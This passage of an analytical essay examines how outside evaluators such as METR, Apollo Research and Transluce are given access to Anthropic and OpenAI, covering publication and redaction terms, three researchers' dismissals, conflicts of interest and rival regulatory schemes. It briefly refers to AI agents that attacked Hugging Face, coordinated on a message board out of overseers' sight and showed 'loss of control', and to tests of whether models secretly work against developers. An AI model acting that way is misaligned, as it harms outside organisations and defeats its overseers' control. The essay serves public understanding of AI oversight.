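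METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking permission. The company can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. If it does, METR can describe what kind of material is missing and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified.

These terms are considerably better for readers than those METR accepted earlier in the year for its trial assessment of four developers. In that trial, any company could withdraw at any point and could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR flagged redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the report.

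UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, describes three tiers of evaluators at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier. A favourable report from the lowest tier should count for less, because readers can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed an unfavourable one.

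Anthropic compares the scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks. METR's access resembles that of the inspectors more than its authority does. Bank inspectors can demand documents and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement or let it lapse.

Some early evidence suggests that METR can publish uncomfortable findings. In early November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. A company that controlled the report might well have preferred one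 that raised less concern.

Anthropic was also working with Accenture, a large consulting company, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Under its own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is the hardest case under that rule because it has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to sell AI services to businesses. This resembles the mixture of auditing and other business that made Arthur Andersen's position at Enron awkward, though it doesn't make Accenture's evaluation dishonest.

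### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research and METR had tested OpenAI's models before. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means trying to work out what is happening inside a model from its internal activity.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will see |
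|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
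| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents |

OpenAI chose the reinforcement learning run that METR will examine, much as the surgeons in Michigan chose which video to send. In such a run, a model is trained by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for doing well. The choice seems defensible, because the largest run is a natural place to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. METR sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI had also provisionally agreed to a second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

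Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months. If they work full time, that comes to about 100 person-weeks, roughly eight times the total for the three earlier embedded engagements at Anthropic and OpenAI. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Goodfire's role differs from that of the other evaluators. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's work, which includes debugging training runs, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps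 to fix a training run is poorly placed to tell the public whether it went well.

### What the assessors can say

OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo's assessors may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's staff who will work on site, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

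Apollo also can't publish anything based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

A refusal could be informative if OpenAI refuses to confirm damaging claims more often than harmless ones. Suppose that half of the claims Apollo wants confirmed are damaging and half are harmless. If OpenAI refuses to confirm 60% of the damaging ones and 20% of the harmless ones, a reader who hears of a refusal should think it 75% likely that the claim was damaging. If it refuses 60% of both, the likelihood stays at 50%. A company that wanted to hide bad news could refuse to confirm many harmless claims too, and give confidentiality as the reason each time. Apollo would help its readers by publishing the total number of requests and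 refusals.

Redaction raises similar problems. OpenAI can remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from the team on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. The most unfavourable findings may often involve confidential material, so Apollo could end up publishing an alarming conclusion without the evidence that would persuade a sceptic.

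Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information.

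The more serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will have access to at least one. These models may be more capable than any the public can use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mainly on a research model. The public report will cover only released models, which are probably the ones OpenAI has already tested most.

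The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the non-profit foundation that oversees OpenAI. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to this committee. This is better than reporting only to the managers whose work is under review. But the committee is part of the organisation, so the arrangement protects the public only if its members are willing to overrule the company's executives. The trusts that ran Nottingham's maternity units and Paterson's hospital also received critical reports from outsiders.

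OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods for evaluators and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* applies these protocols to the whole programme. Delaying publication is sensible when a report describes an exploitable security flaw, but it is less justified when the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

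### Employee-like access

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system that OpenAI's staff use. She pointed out that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation.

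Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The article points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR had written that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The article discloses that the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the footnote is OpenAI's own statement.

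OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list, and that the attestation process let them use what they learned informally. One of its managers, Lama Ahmad, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for the safety claims.

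The critics are right on the narrow point. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate what it negotiated. Anthropic's agreement with METR, signed a month earlier, shows that a developer can offer more. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start cautiously, but not why it promised employee-like access in September.

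The assessments may still be useful, because six people with four months and access to training records could find a great deal, and the published terms at least show which questions they couldn't pursue. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but insists that the programme breaks Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September. OpenAI may well have met the Accord, which requires much less than the pledge.

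California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. These are allegations, which OpenAI can contest. A party to a lawsuit can usually ask a court to order the other side to hand over relevant documents, which none of the four assessors can do.

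### Three dismissals

How much evaluators can learn from employees also depends on whether employees feel safe talking to them. In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his final call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and said he never had. He called the dismissals pretextual and worried that OpenAI would use them as an excuse to end its relationship with METR.

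The three also published a joint letter, which Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* summarises. They said that they had followed the working norms of the time and had communicated with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives. They denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's new model designs. They said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive about it. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models' reasoning.

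OpenAI denied that it had dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and said an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company also claimed the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and six weeks later it signed an agreement with METR, so Balesni's specific fear did not come true.

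Outsiders can't tell who is right because the evidence is in OpenAI's internal records, which the company hasn't published. Mowshowitz observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's history, but most of them had seen no more of the evidence than anyone else. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that many colleagues also broke, and OpenAI may have enforced it against people it had come to distrust.

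The effect on other employees is much the same whichever account is correct. Someone at OpenAI who sees a problem and knows an evaluator has to guess what the company allows them to say, and the penalty for guessing wrong is now obvious. The approved lists in the November agreements could help a little, because an employee on Apollo's list has permission to talk, which is safer than relying on an informal norm. But OpenAI writes the list, and the employees with the most worrying things to report may not be on it.

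The law gives such employees limited help. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects safety staff at large AI developers who report certain serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the authority to act. It doesn't extend the same protection to staff who report to outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo. An AI researcher who is afraid to report a problem is in a similar position to a midwife in Nottingham who is afraid to criticise a colleague, although the researcher can find another job more easily.

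### A small field with few funders

The three researchers' careers also show how closely evaluators and developers are connected. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni worked for Apollo Research and Korbak for the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo is now assessing OpenAI, which dismissed Balesni. The dismissal could make Apollo's staff tougher on OpenAI or more careful not to seem resentful, and readers of the report will have no way to tell.

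Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that colleagues, friends and partners in the field often work on opposite sides of an evaluation. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. When the article appeared, he was head of safety at CAISI, the American government's institute, and his wife was a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

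Coefficient Giving had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. Many of the other donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money. These foundations have no obvious reason to want a flattering report on OpenAI, but if the same few funders support most evaluators, those evaluators may share blind spots about which risks matter.

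The ties could therefore bias evaluators in two directions. Friendship with developers' staff, or the hope of a job with them, might make evaluators lenient, while a shared conviction that AI is dangerous might make them too quick to see a threat. Transformer quotes a paper that raises the concern that researchers over-interpret signs of "rogue" behaviour in AI models, and compares this to mistakes made fifty years ago by researchers studying language in apes. The two biases might partly cancel out on average, but nobody has measured either, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same size in any particular report.

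The studies of promotion committees suggest that close colleagues are the most important evaluators to exclude. That would be difficult in AI, because few people have both the skill to examine a frontier model and no connection to the companies that build them. Some of these people work at universities, where AI safety has become a very popular subject, according to Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher quoted by Transformer. But academics rarely have access to the best models, and their normal publication process is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

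### Evaluators who refuse payment

METR and Transluce have tried to remove at least the financial tie. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, so neither can lose a fee for that work by writing a critical report. This goes further than the reforms in Gujarat, where a central pool still paid the auditors.

These evaluators still accept help in kind. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to their models and free tokens to run them. OpenAI will pay for the computing in Transluce's pilot and provide devices and workspace. Such help is hard to avoid, since only the developer can run its unreleased models. It also makes evaluators dependent on the developer in a more basic way than a fee would, because METR can find another donor, but nobody else can supply access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI withdraws it.

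Donations also limit how much evaluation there can be. METR has funding commitments of about $71 million, which is a lot for a non-profit of its kind. Keeping 20 evaluators, the size of one of INPO's visiting teams, permanently at each of five developers would cost $50 million a year if each evaluator cost $500,000 a year in salary and overheads. METR's commitments would cover that for about 17 months. The developers could easily pay it, which is why most proposals for larger schemes rely on their money but include rules meant to stop them from choosing how it is spent.

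### Rival arrangements

There are at least eight ways to organise outside evaluation of AI developers, and several could work together. The table shows who would appoint, pay and restrict the evaluators in each.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the evaluator | Who pays | Who can compel disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts under the White House Accord | The developer | The developer or donors | Nobody |
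| Annual audits required by law | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | Usually the developer | The state, if the law provides for it |
| State-approved private certifiers | The developer, from an approved list | The developer | The certifier, by threatening to withdraw the certificate |
| The EU code of practice | The developer | Usually the developer | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
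| Government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | Nobody, where agreements are voluntary |
| An auditor of auditors | The developer, from supervised auditors | The developer, plus a levy for the supervisor | The supervisor, from the auditors |
| Pooled funding | An independent manager | All developers together | Nobody, unless a law adds the power |
| Protected independent researchers | The researchers themselves | Researchers or donors | Nobody |

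The best argument for voluntary contracts is speed. METR was working inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's pledge, whereas a law can take years. Companies and evaluators can also try different terms and compare them, and Anthropic's more generous terms have already made OpenAI's harder to defend. But the Accord imposes no penalty on a company that does very little, and the companies most in need of evaluation may give evaluators the least access.

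A legal duty to have annual audits, the approach in Illinois SB 315, would apply to reluctant companies too, so none could gain by waiting for others to go first. But Gujarat's old rules showed that mandatory audits achieve little if companies still choose and pay the auditors. A year is also a long gap between audits in AI. OpenAI's agents carried out in a single week most of the activity that METR and Redwood investigated.

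California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This would have given companies a reason to seek certification without forcing them to, and certifiers could have updated their standards faster than a legislature can. But developers might look for the most lenient certifier, as bond issuers did with rating agencies, so the state would have to be willing to withdraw a certifier's approval.

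AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency and that the public have a way to report their misconduct. Registration is cheap and would at least create a record of who audits whom. It would probably not do much more by itself, because Gujarat's auditors misreported even though the state could revoke the certificates they needed to work.

The European Union has gone furthest in backing evaluation with legal power. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. The two main exceptions are for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that have looked for a qualified evaluator but failed to find one. The second exception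 could matter a lot because the field of evaluators is so small.

The European Commission backs the code and has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. It can demand documents, request access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission is the closest equivalent in AI to the regulator that backs INPO. However, the Act mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to models that a company uses only internally in California.

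Government institutes have a different advantage in that no developer is their client. They can also draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyber attacks that a private evaluator couldn't obtain. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. These agreements are voluntary, so neither institute can use them to force a company to show it a model. Governments also change their priorities, and an institute whose funding depends on a minister may be reluctant to criticise a company that the minister wants to attract.

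A body that inspects evaluators' work could make better use of scarce specialists. The one Brundage and colleagues propose, modelled on the PCAOB, would not have to repeat all of that work, so a small team of experts could raise the standard of many assessments, including those that developers commission themselves. However, the team would have to recruit from the same small field, and former colleagues of the evaluators might hesitate to criticise them. It would also need access to the developers' confidential records to check whether an evaluator had missed something.

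Pooled funding, which Koivula and Tlaie proposed for AI, would keep evaluators from depending on a single client or a few foundations. If the five developers in the earlier example shared the $50 million equally, each would pay $10 million a year, and none could reduce its share by getting a better report. But developers could still refuse to give evaluators access, so pooled funding works best alongside a legal duty to provide it.

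Legal protection for independent researchers probably costs less than any other measure. A researcher who tests a model's safeguards through an ordinary account may break the company's terms of use, lose the account and, in the worst case, face a lawsuit. Signatories of the EU code's safety chapter promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, such as respecting users' confidential data and disclosing flaws responsibly. In most cases, the company can ask these evaluators to delay publication by at most 30 business days.

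The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment used a service open to OpenAI's customers, so they did not need OpenAI to choose them or approve their question. Protection of this kind would bring in people from outside the small circle of established evaluators, with different training and blind spots. These outsiders could still examine only what a company offers to the public, so they could not have discovered the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face.
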